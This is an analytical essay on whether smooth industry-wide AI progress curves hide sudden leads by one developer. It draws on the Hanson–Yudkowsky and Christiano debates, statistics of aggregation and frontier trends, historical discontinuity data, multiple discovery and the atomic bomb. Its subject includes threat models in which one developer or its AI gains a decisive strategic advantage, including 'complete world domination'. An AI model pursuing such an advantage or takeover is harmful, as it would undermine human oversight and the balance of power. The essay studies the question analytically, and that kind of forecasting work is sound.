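# Sudden advantages for one AI developer within a smooth industry-wide trend

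## How a steady trend can contain sudden jumps

Researchers usually measure progress in artificial intelligence across the whole field. They plot either the average score of many AI systems or the best score anyone has reached by each date, using one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or a combination of many. Any such curve is an aggregate trend, and one that tracks the best score is a frontier trend. These curves often climb fairly steadily for years, and people cite that steadiness as evidence on the separate question of whether one developer could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest.

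A smooth industry-wide trend is weak evidence that there were no local jumps, meaning sudden rises in the capability of one developer or system. An average combines the results of many developers, and a frontier includes only the best results, so a local jump may not show up in either.

A good deal of thinking about AI and power rests on the inference that if progress is smooth across the whole field, it will be smooth for each project. An error here would matter, because governments and rival companies can probably restrain a developer who is a few weeks ahead but might not be able to restrain one who is years ahead. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases an argument that its author had heard several times. According to this argument, discontinuous jumps in technology are very rare and one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world,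 so growth will look like the Industrial Revolution, with many parties advancing together, trading and stealing technology, and forming coalitions against whoever is in front. That conclusion is about individual projects, so a smooth curve for the whole field supports it only if the inference holds.

### The debate over local and global takeoff

The question took its present form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the future of AI in a long series of posts on their shared blog. An e-book collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*), meaning one that took weeks or hours and happened inside one AI system. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson restated the claim less kindly, as the idea that a cheap, unnoticed machine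 in a basement might over a weekend become powerful enough to take over the world.

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson agrees that change will be rapid once AI can replace most human workers, but he expects it to spread across the world instead of gathering in one system. In his view, the disagreement over where change will happen is about how lumpy progress is, meaning whether it arrives in a few large packages or many small ones. A team that found a large enough lump could leap well ahead of the others.

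In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky asks why the leading economy does not pull further and further ahead, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at about 3 percent, because a country that is catching up can easily import what others have already worked out. By contrast, genetic improvements in early humans never reached chimpanzees, so the gap between the two kept growing.

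From this he sketched two extremes. At the local end, there are few leading projects, and they publish little. Their systems differ so much in design that an improvement to one does not help another, and the first system to start improving itself turns a seven-day lead into one that no competitor can close. At the global end, many similar systems trade improvements freely, and nobody can solve 90 percent of a hard problem before somebody else can solve 88 percent of it. Most of these conditions concern what passes from one developer to another, which a curve for the whole field does not show.

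In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "decisive strategic advantage" to technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable [an actor] to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who generally expects gradual change, wrote that several routes to such an advantage depended on whether capabilities could jump rapidly and unexpectedly. He was commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book.

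### Average, frontier and gap

People confuse three quantities in these arguments. The field average is the typical level of all developers, or equivalently their total output divided by their number. The frontier is the best level that any developer has reached. The capability gap is how much better the leader is than the runner-up. Another measure of the leader's advantage is the time lag, which is how long the runner-up will take to reach the leader's current level.

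The worry about one developer gaining a sudden advantage is about the gap between developers. But people tend to plot the average and the frontier, partly because they are easier to measure. Plotting the frontier takes only one good result per date, while measuring a gap takes results from at least two developers on the same test at about the same time.

The average, the frontier and the gap can move separately. The average can rise because weak developers improve while the leader makes no progress. If only one developer is making progress, the frontier can rise while the average hardly moves. The gap can widen or close almost however the other two change.

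### Why averages come out smooth

An extreme case of uneven progress is an industry of N equal-sized firms that each advance only in jumps of a fixed size. Each firm jumps at random times, on average r times a year, and independently of the others.

Over T years a single firm makes rT jumps on average. For random events of this sort, which statisticians call a Poisson process, the variance of the count equals its mean. The standard deviation is therefore √(rT), and the fluctuation relative to the mean is √(rT) divided by rT, or 1/√(rT). The industry as a whole makes NrT jumps on average, with a standard deviation of √(NrT). Its relative fluctuation is

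1/√(NrT).

If there are 25 firms and each jumps about once in two years, r is 0.5. Over one year, the fluctuation for a single firm is 1/√0.5, or about 141 percent of its average yearly progress. The industry averages 12.5 jumps a year, so its fluctuation is 1/√12.5, or about 28 percent. A single firm makes no progress in 61 percent of years, while the chance that the whole industry makes none in a given year is about four in a million. Over five-year periods the industry's fluctuation falls to 13 percent, so a plot of its total progress at five-year intervals would be close to a straight line even though all of that progress came from jumps.

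The formula contains N and r only as a product, so different patterns of progress can produce equally smooth totals. An average of 12.5 jumps a year could come from 25 firms that each leap once every two years, or from one firm that takes 12 or 13 small steps a year. The total fluctuates by 28 percent in both cases. Someone who sees only the total can therefore estimate the product, but can't tell whether individual firms move in leaps or small steps.

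Real jumps differ in size, which makes the total fluctuate somewhat more. If c is the standard deviation of jump sizes divided by their mean, the fluctuation grows by a factor of √(1 + c²). When c is 1, which is a wide spread, the industry's yearly fluctuation rises from 28 to 40 percent and the single firm's from 141 to 200 percent. The firm's fluctuation is still √25, or five, times the industry's.

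Independence is the more fragile assumption. Developers buy the same new chips and read the same papers, so their good years tend to coincide. If the yearly progress of any two firms has a correlation of 0.2, the industry's fluctuation in the example rises from 28 to 68 percent, and adding more firms would barely reduce it, because shared causes do not average out. This complicates using an aggregate curve to infer either that one developer has gained an advantage or that none has. If every developer installs a new chip in the same quarter, for example, the average rises suddenly even though no developer has gained on the others.

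### Lumpy plants and a smoother economy

Factory investment is a well-studied case of this pattern. *Capital Adjustment Patterns in Manufacturing Plants* (Doms and Dunne, 1998) examined more than 13,700 plants from over 300 industries and found that many go through episodes of very large investment, with great variation between plants. *Explaining Investment* gives figures from an earlier version of that work, which followed 12,000 large American plants from 1972 to 1988. More than half of the plants had a year in which their capital grew by close to 50 percent. Over a quarter of an average plant's investment in those seventeen years, and perhaps as much as 40 percent, fell in a single year or project, compared with about 6 percent per year if spending had been even.

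A plant buys a new production line when it needs one and then leaves it alone. Other plants do the same in other years, so total national investment is much smoother than investment at any one plant. A model in which every plant adjusts its capital a little at a time can track that total fairly well even though it describes individual plants badly. The model does worst at turning points, where we can observe independence failing because a common shock leads many plants to buy equipment at once.

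The investment record shows that large numbers of real organisations can invest in bursts even when a gradual model describes their total investment well. The parallel with AI extends only to this averaging. A factory that installs a new production line gains no power over other factories, so nobody would worry about it.

Hanson made a version of the averaging argument shortly before the debate, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He reasons that if a large system with many interacting parts improves smoothly, a system made of such systems should improve more smoothly still, and the world economy most smoothly of all. World output fits this pattern. It grew relatively steadily from 1950 to 2003 despite enormous technical change, and no particular technology had much effect on its growth. This is decent evidence that a single invention rarely moves the whole economy. It is little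 help in judging whether a single company can pull ahead of its rivals, because companies also rose and collapsed throughout those decades without much effect on world output.

### When one firm is a large part of the total

The square-root rule assumed firms of equal size, and few industries look like that. Let firm i have a share sᵢ of total output, with the shares adding up to 1, and let a firm's jumps be proportional to its size. The variance of the total then depends on the sum of the squared shares, and the formula keeps its form if one replaces N by the effective number of firms:

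1/Σsᵢ².

With N equal firms, each share is 1/N, the squared shares add up to 1/N, and the effective number of firms is N. If instead one of 26 firms has half the output and the other 25 have 2 percent each, the squared shares add up to 0.25 + 25 × 0.0004, or 0.26, and the effective number is 3.8. If each firm still jumps once in two years, the industry's yearly fluctuation is 72 percent, compared with 28 percent for 26 equal firms.

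*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) builds a theory of business cycles on this point, rejecting the older view that the fortunes of single firms cancel out in a large economy. On that view, if a typical firm's growth varies by 12 percent a year and there are a million equal firms, the economy's growth should vary by 12 percent divided by 1,000, or 0.012 percent. Real economies vary by around 1 percent, so economists looked for causes that hit every firm together, such as wars, inflation or changes of policy.

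Gabaix objects that firm sizes have a fat tail, meaning a few firms are enormously larger than the rest. In the United States the sizes come close to Zipf's law, under which the number of firms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size. Under Zipf's law, volatility shrinks in proportion to 1/ln N instead of 1/√N, where N is the number of firms. For a million firms the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14, so nearly all of the smoothing disappears. Gabaix puts American sales figures for 2008 into the sum of squares and gets a volatility of 0.63 percent from the independent fortunes of firms alone. The United States has millions of firms, but an economy of about 350 equal firms would fluctuate as much.

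Gabaix assumes that a big firm's growth is about as volatile, in percentage terms, as a small firm's. If Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, whatever happens to Walmart affects the new ones too, so the company does not become steadier in the way a collection of independent shops would. Similarly, a large AI laboratory may have thousands of researchers, but if they all contribute to one main line of models, a good or bad decision about that line affects everything the laboratory makes.

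The evidence for the theory is fairly good, though people disagree about how widely it applies. Gabaix finds that movements particular to the 100 largest American firms account for about a third of the variation in the country's output growth. The most extreme cases come from small countries. Nokia, for example, contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's growth in 2000. Shocks to large firms also help to explain why smaller countries have more volatile economies, according to di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012). Arata, however, calculates that Japan's largest firms are not large enough to cause substantial swings in its national output. The disagreement is about whether particular economies are concentrated enough for the effect to matter, since no one in the debate disputes the sum-of-squares calculation itself.

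In a concentrated field like AI, a smooth total is better evidence about the dominant developer than it would be in a field of equally sized developers. In the example of 26 firms, a jump by the big firm moves the total 25 times as far as a proportionally equal jump by a small one, so a long smooth stretch would suggest that the big firm had not jumped. Jumps by small firms are still hard to see, because if one of them tripled its output while the rest stood still, the total would rise by only 4 percent.

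### Why the frontier can stay on schedule

AI researchers often plot the frontier, which is the highest score at each date, instead of an average. This also hides information, because it leaves out all the lower scores, as two hypothetical cases show. In both, the frontier has been rising by 10 points a year on some test, and lab A leads with 100 points.

In one case, lab B starts the year at 88, 12 points behind lab A. A has a mediocre year and reaches 104, while B finds something important and jumps to 110. B has gained 22 points, more than two years of normal frontier progress, and now leads by 6. Passing the leader in one step like this is called leapfrogging. The frontier has still advanced by the usual 10 points, from 100 to 110.

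If a lab starts d points behind the leader and jumps by J points, it ends up J − d points above the old frontier. The first d points only close the gap with the leader, so they don't raise the frontier. In the example, J is 22 and d is 12, so the frontier rises by the usual 10 points. The further behind a lab starts, the more it can jump in a year without the frontier rising faster than usual.

In the other case, B starts at 98, almost level with A. A makes its usual progress and reaches 110, while B stalls at 99. The gap grows from 2 points to 11. At 10 points a year, that takes B from about ten weeks behind to more than a year behind. The frontier again rises from 100 to 110. A gained its new advantage because B had a bad year, without any developer making a sudden leap.

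| What happens in the year | Lab A | Lab B | Average of the two | Frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep pace | 100 → 110 | 98 → 108 | 99 → 109 | 100 → 110 | 2 → 2 |
| B leaps past A | 100 → 104 | 88 → 110 | 94 → 107 | 100 → 110 | 12 → 6, with B ahead |
| B stalls | 100 → 110 | 98 → 99 | 99 → 104.5 | 100 → 110 | 2 → 11 |
| A leaps | 100 → 130 | 98 → 108 | 99 → 119 | 100 → 130 | 2 → 22 |

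A sudden jump by one lab is noticeable in the average when there are only two labs, but it would hardly be noticeable with 25.

Competition helps to keep progress at the frontier regular, because when the leader has a slow year, a lab close behind may have a good one and take over. Suppose again that each lab jumps once every two years on average. The chance that no lab near the front jumps in a given year is 22 percent if there are three such labs and below 1 percent if there are ten. These figures somewhat overstate how regular the frontier is, since not every jump carries a lab past the leader, but sudden jumps by different labs can still combine into what looks like a steady trend.

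The last row of the table shows the kind of jump that does appear in a frontier trend. When the existing leader makes a large leap, there are no d points to subtract, so the whole leap appears. A has made three years of progress in one, which is a discontinuity. A discontinuity is an advance far above the earlier trend, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress it equals. A follower's leap also appears if it is big enough, but only in part. If B had gone from 88 to 130, a gain of 42 points, the frontier would have risen by 30.

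A smooth frontier means that nobody published a result far above the best earlier one during the period it covers. This counts against the more dramatic stories about sudden takeoff as a description of the past. But the frontier doesn't show whether the lead changed hands or how far behind the second-best developer was.

A sudden jump in the frontier does not prove that any developer has gained an advantage. If developer A goes from 100 to 130 because of a method that developer B has also learned, B may go from 98 to 128, leaving the gap at 2 points. The simple remedy in all these cases is to add a second line to the chart for the runner-up.

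### What no published curve contains

A second line would still have to rest on published results, and companies can finish a model, use it themselves and release it much later, or never. Suppose lab A finishes a model in January that would score 110, and keeps it inside the company until December. A's best published score stays at 100 all year, the same as that of a rival whose best model really does score 100. At the trend's rate of 10 points a year, A is a year ahead, and it can spend that year using the better model in its own research. The published frontier then reaches 110 in December, in line with the trend. Such secrecy was one of the conditions in Yudkowsky's local extreme. He compared it to hedge funds that guard their methods, and to the physicist Leo Szilard, who did not immediately tell the world about the nuclear chain reaction.

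A chart also misses events that begin and end between measurements. If someone records the frontier every December, the chart won't show a lead that opens in February and closes in October. More frequent measurement reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours, and a chart with one point per quarter could show such an event only after it was over.

Enormous local jumps may also be too rare to show up in a short record. Suppose a field produces one every twenty years on average. A ten-year record would then have a 61 percent chance of containing none. Ten years without a jump should lower the estimate of how often they occur, but not to near zero.

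Whether progress looks sudden also depends on what is measured. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the debate, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can gauge it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The growth rate is the same in both years, and a researcher who later found the right scale could draw a regular curve through them. A constant lag in time can likewise produce a growing gap in capability. A runner-up that is always one year behind has an effective IQ of 5 when the leader has 15, and hardly anyone cares which is ahead. When the leader reaches 200, the runner-up has only 66.

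## The argument from crowded fields

Christiano expects gradual change mainly because he thinks that when many well-funded groups pursue the same goal, they soon use up the large, easy gains, so no group can suddenly get far ahead of the rest. AI is now a crowded field of this kind. If he is right, large sudden advantages for one developer should be rare. His argument does not rest on smooth curves for the whole field, which could hide such advantages.

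Christiano made the argument in *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it in a long online chat, which began with Yudkowsky objecting to the essay section by section.

### Why money should make progress gradual

According to this argument, if an improvement would be very valuable, many groups will work on it and investors will fund them. These groups find the easy gains early. After that, a leading group can improve only by finding something its rivals missed or succeeding where they failed, and most of the remaining gains are small.

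A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and, in Christiano's view, usually almost as useful. Suppose a company could raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, he reasons, it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that merely transformed the world, because its owner would have earned enormous profits for six months. He therefore expects somebody to build the weaker system first, so the more powerful one would arrive in a world that already had something close to it.

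In 2021 he estimated that the world spent roughly $10 billion a year on AI research, and he expected trillions by the time AI was powerful enough to rival the rest of the economy. A project that tried to outdo the world at that point would be "competing with an industry that has invested trillions in cumulative R&D". He accepted that somebody might still pull ahead. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the field went from $100 billion of research in its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

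Christiano readily accepts that neglected problems produce jumps. Something is easier to improve when people have spent little on it, so progress can leap when a large laboratory takes over a problem from a lone programmer. He explains the jump made by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, this way, although he and Yudkowsky disagree about how big it was.

He also accepts that local jumps happen in crowded fields. A team whose system barely works may learn one missing training trick and improve enormously, which he expects to happen "all the time for individual AI projects". He doubts only that it happens to projects at the frontier, which have already made the easy gains. His position therefore allows leapfrogging, as long as the lab that jumps ends up only slightly ahead of the old leader.

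His best-known prediction is even less about individual developers. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He gives a faster takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. World output is an aggregate, so the prediction could come true even if one company were far ahead of the others.

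Small steps keep a leader's advantage small only if rivals soon match them, because otherwise the same developer could take one step after another. Christiano applied this reasoning to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. He thought Nvidia could charge about ten times its costs because the market had been too small to attract much competition, and he predicted that competition from Google and others would reduce the markup as the market grew. The market grew, but Nvidia's profit margins rose over the next few years. Demand may have grown faster than rivals could supply it. Even so, Nvidia had a valuable lead that a great deal of money did not quickly remove.

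### Precursors with most of the parts

Yudkowsky agrees that every technology has precursors but denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. He asks which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and which cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower than the Flyer. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the biological machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world.

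These examples concern two different things: how technology affects capability, and how capability affects outcomes. Chimpanzees and early aeroplanes illustrate sharp changes in capability. Amazon and Bitcoin are weaker evidence of such changes, because customers and traders tend to gather in one place, so a shop with almost equally good software could end up with almost no customers. But they show that a small capability gap can have very large consequences. This matters for AI even if Christiano is right that the leading labs advance in small steps, since one small step might take a developer past a point where its AI could rapidly improve itself.

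Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee example is that evolution had not been selecting for skill at science or technology, so a simple change could make an enormous difference to it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years, remembers that it needs a sales department, and goes from almost no sales to millions overnight. AI companies want useful systems and look for such omissions, so the easy changes should already be in the product. This is a good reason to give the chimpanzee example less weight, though it does not show that companies can recognise every important omission.

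Yudkowsky's strongest point about individual developers is that only one group may know how to combine familiar parts. He cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He says its pieces had precedents elsewhere in the field, but only DeepMind knew how to build something so complicated from them without an example to copy. Christiano replied that he did not know how large the protein research community was, and guessed that the program's value was small. On his theory, a jump would be unsurprising in a field with little money.

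If Yudkowsky is right about combining parts, counting the groups in a field overstates the competition for any particular advance. Fifty laboratories may read the same papers while only two have the engineers, computing power and practical experience to use them. Money helps a rival acquire all of these, but building a team that works well together may still take years.

Yudkowsky also doubted that AI would attract huge investments before a much more powerful system appeared. He argued that regulators can keep useful technology off the market, so early systems might earn too little to draw that money. Christiano expected plenty of demand from factories, chipmakers and other industries. He has been closer to right on this point, since investors put enormous sums into AI long before it could do most human work.

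### Where a field ends

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that Christiano's prediction depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. When a startup overtakes large companies, one can say it succeeded because nobody else was working on its particular problem, even though it also belonged to the crowded software industry. Similarly, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers began, but many more had worked on flight in general, including balloons and airships.

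The argument from crowded fields makes it easy to excuse a failed prediction. If a small group discovered "Technology X" and leapt ahead of every AI company, a defender of the argument could say that AI had been crowded but Technology X had not. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about somebody investing a billion dollars in an odd corner of AI where nobody else had yet invested a hundred million. Christiano expects the system that matters most to be a clear example of technology that already earns trillions, which rules out a system based on a technology that earns little.

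One reply to Kosoy is that how broadly a field is defined should affect how smoothly it progresses. Narrow fields contain fewer projects, so they progress in bigger jumps than a broad field, which averages over many narrow ones. Kosoy found this helpful but asked how to do the averaging. A few inventions have far larger effects than the rest, so they can still change the total, much as a few giant firms can move a national economy. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, might look like a modest advance when averaged over all branches of military technology, but its effect was enormous.

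Christiano replies that new approaches usually start out worse than the old ones. In a small field nobody may notice a new approach until it overtakes the old one, but in a large field people notice earlier and invest heavily while it is still behind, as he thinks they did with solar power, digital computers, cars and deep learning. An observer can then plot the progress of both approaches and estimate when the curves will cross.

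How much warning this gives depends on the technology. Kosoy pointed out that turning an idea into a working product takes less work for software than for most machinery, so a new software approach might spend less time visibly behind. Christiano himself noted that a private project can put in, say, twenty person-years of work before announcing anything, so outsiders see a jump even though its members saw steady improvement. He thought such surprises were becoming rarer.

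Kosoy also suggested that gradual progress may cause crowding. If a field offers many small, profitable improvements, ordinary researchers can contribute and companies will hire a lot of them, whereas only a few people can make very large improvements in a field that offers only a few. The present crowd in AI would then be stronger evidence about the kind of progress available now than about whether a large advance lies ahead.

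These replies work fairly well against the idea that an unknown group will overtake a trillion-dollar industry, because most new methods need a lot of work and people with money are looking for them. The replies are weaker when the developer with the new method is already one of the leaders, because it has the money and staff to develop the method quickly and in private. Even if rivals expect the method, they may not know how to reproduce it.

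The boundary problem would be less serious if people counted competitors before an advance instead of after it. They would need to identify the groups that could make the advance and estimate how long each would take. This is harder than counting companies or adding up their spending, but it would stop defenders of the argument from narrowing the definition of the field whenever one developer suddenly pulled ahead.

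### How often technologies have jumped

Yudkowsky's favourite examples are the Wright brothers, nuclear weapons and Bitcoin, while Christiano's are chess programs, computers, ships and the Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this exchange of analogies "reference class tennis", and warns that AI can be compared with enough things to support almost any conclusion. A count of many technologies is harder to skew by choosing convenient examples.

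The best-known count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). AI Impacts looked for inventions that people thought had caused sudden progress, chose measures that might show it, and collected historical data on 38 trends from 21 case studies. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, their results give a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

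They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine reached 800 five years later, that was 100 years of progress in 5 years, which they would call a discontinuity of 95 years. They counted discontinuities of at least 10 years, called those of at least 100 years "large", and called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

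Ten events caused discontinuities that were both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses them one by one.

| Event | What improved | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
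| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing with a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of crossing with a military payload | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

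Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. On average, such jumps supplied 14 percent of a trend's total progress, so most progress came in other ways, even though the researchers had chosen the trends for their jumps. This supports Christiano's view of what is typical. But a third of the trends is a large share if such jumps are supposed to be nearly impossible.

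The forecaster Nuño Sempere did a rougher survey of 50 technologies that he had not chosen for being likely to show jumps, and judged that 12 had a big discontinuity. If a third of those proved large and robust on closer inspection, which is only a guess, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

Several of the ten cases fit Christiano's exception for neglected problems. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea. It ran at a loss for years. The size of its jump depends on the choice of trend, and falls to 11 or 13 years if one assumes that ship sizes were already accelerating. Germany built the Paris Gun in the First World War to frighten Parisians. It could fire a shell about 25 miles into the air, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.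 Neither jump came from intense competition over something very valuable.

The jump in transatlantic speed that came with the first non-stop flight is harder to explain by neglect, because a newspaper had offered a large prize and several teams were preparing to fly. Liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were improving more quickly, but they could not yet fly the roughly 1,600 miles required, so they did not appear in the record of crossing speeds. When Alcock and Brown crossed in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

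An observer who followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump, as Christiano's reply to Kosoy would suggest. The record still jumped, because a gradual improvement in range allowed years of improvement in speed to count all at once. The jump probably gave the winners little lasting advantage over the other teams. A crowded field may therefore do more to shorten leads than to prevent jumps.

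Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, are another case that fits the argument poorly, because more attention to them sped up progress without making it smooth. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected superconductor, a ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and the discovery set off rapid work on similar materials. The larger jump came the following year, when researchers found that one of these materials worked above 90 kelvin.

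The study is less informative about leads. Most of its trends follow the best result in the world, so they can miss leapfrogging. For example, AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018, but programs may have leapt past one another many times in those years.

The thresholds are also too high for this purpose. A lab that suddenly gained three years on its rivals would have an extraordinary advantage in a field that moves as fast as AI, but a three-year jump is too small to count as even a moderate discontinuity in the study.

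### Discoveries made more than once

A better test of whether rivals soon catch up is how often several people make the same discovery independently. Suppose n groups are each capable of a discovery and would each make it at an average rate of λ per year, independently of the others. On average the first group succeeds after 1/(nλ) years. If it keeps the discovery secret, the next group succeeds a further

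1/((n − 1)λ)

years later. If each group would need five years on average by itself, λ is 0.2. With ten groups, the first succeeds after six months and another follows about seven months later. With two groups, the wait for the second is five years. If fifty labs work on AI but only two can combine the necessary parts, the lead will last as long as it would in a field of two.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including Newton's and Leibniz's calculus. They argued that inventions become nearly inevitable once a culture has the necessary parts. The sociologist Robert Merton and his collaborator Elinor Barber later studied 264 cases of multiple discovery. Of these, 179 involved two people or groups, 51 involved three, and the rest involved more. Merton concluded that multiple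 discovery is the normal pattern in science.

The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2012 that most important inventions are made by several people independently at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone at the patent office on the same day. Lemley thought that real exceptions often came from accidents, where nobody had been looking for the invention.

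Lists of multiple discoveries leave out the single ones, so their length does not show what share of discoveries are multiple. A rough estimate is possible if the number of independent finders is assumed to follow a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The ratio of threefold to twofold discoveries is then μ/3. Merton counted 51 threefold and 179 twofold discoveries, a ratio of 0.285, which makes μ about 0.85. The ratio of single to twofold discoveries is 2/μ, or about 2.3, which implies roughly 420 single discoveries alongside his 264 multiple ones. On this estimate, about 61 percent of discoveries had only one finder.

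That figure is crude because some discoveries are much easier than others and attract far more people. The records are also biased in both directions. They may miss a multiple discovery because a scientist abandoned the work after learning that somebody else had published first, or include a false one because historians treated two rather different inventions as the same.

The intervals between discoveries matter as much as the number of discoverers. In about a fifth of Merton's cases, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten years or more apart. Two discoveries ten years apart are good evidence that an idea did not depend on one genius, but if an AI company had the idea first and kept it secret, its rivals could be without it for those ten years.

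### Two proofs on the same day

Anthropic and OpenAI nearly tied on 23 November 2026, when they released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic first. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the most famous question in theoretical computer science. It concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent, which each turn a square grid of numbers into a single number. Computers can calculate the determinant efficiently. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Both companies also supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

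The near-tie shows that both companies were able to prove the theorem by that date. This is evidence against a large gap between them in mathematics, and it is the sort of result Christiano's argument would lead us to expect from two rich competitors with similar technology.

The same-day release is weaker evidence about the time lag. Companies choose when to release results, and either could have had its proof for weeks. In the example with ten independent groups, the second discovery has only about a 0.5 percent chance of following within a day of the first. The timing therefore suggests that something linked the dates. Both companies' models may have become good enough at about the same time, in which case each might have found a proof within days of trying. Or one company may have hurried out a finished proof because it had heard about the other's.

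A proof is also a pass-or-fail test. Both systems could have produced a correct proof even if one needed a few hours and no human help and the other needed months of computing and a team of mathematicians. It is also impossible to tell from a tie between two companies how far behind the third was. An estimate of how often rivals match each other would need to include the theorems that only one company proved, which get less attention than simultaneous proofs. The dates on which Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems first found the proofs, and the computing and human help they used, would be better evidence of the gap between the two companies than the release dates.

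## The atomic bomb and the American monopoly

The Manhattan Project, a secret American wartime programme with British and Canadian partners, tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. No rival was close to building one, and the Soviet Union did not test its own until four years later. This is the clearest case of one project leaping ahead of the rest of the world. But the size of the leap depends heavily on how it is measured, and the United States never turned its lead into world dominance.

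In late 1942 the bomb existed only on paper. By June 1944 the project employed 125,310 people, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013). Workers kept leaving and being replaced, and Wellerstein estimates that building the wartime bombs took about half a million people in all, or one American in 250. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1 percent of American spending on the war.

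Most of the money went to producing nuclear material for the bombs. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The project separated this kind at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium, which can also sustain such a reaction, at Hanford, Washington. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge and $390 million for Hanford, out of a total of $1.89 billion. Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the bombs, cost $74 million, 4 percent of the total.

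A chart of the best publicly known explosive would have shown no sign of this work until August 1945.

### The threshold in a chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and one initial split leads on average to a total of

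1/(1 − k)

splits. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, and either releases a negligible amount of energy. Above 1, the reaction grows. If k is 2, then 80 doublings, which take about a millionth of a second, split nearly as many atoms as there are in a kilogram of uranium. That releases about as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, and 99.9 percent of it comes from the last ten doublings.

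In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface for k to reach 1, so a bomb with half the necessary material does not explode at all. This is an extreme example of Yudkowsky's point that a precursor may have most of the parts but almost none of the effect.

Yudkowsky has compared AI to a pile of uranium that suddenly goes from almost inert to highly reactive at a threshold. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that this discontinuity is different from the jump in the power of weapons, which happened because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. A chemical explosive with a threshold would still be roughly as powerful as TNT. The threshold did rule out a series of weak, cheap nuclear bombs that might have filled the gap between chemical explosives and the atomic bomb.

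In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano accepts both points. He thinks the case for a discontinuity is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology, and says his expectation of gradual progress does not lead him to a strong prediction about them.

### What jumped and what did not

| Measure | Conventional weapons | First atomic bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per kilogram, with TNT as 1 | Less than 2 | 4,500 |
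| B-29 bombers needed to do the damage at Hiroshima | 220 | 1 |
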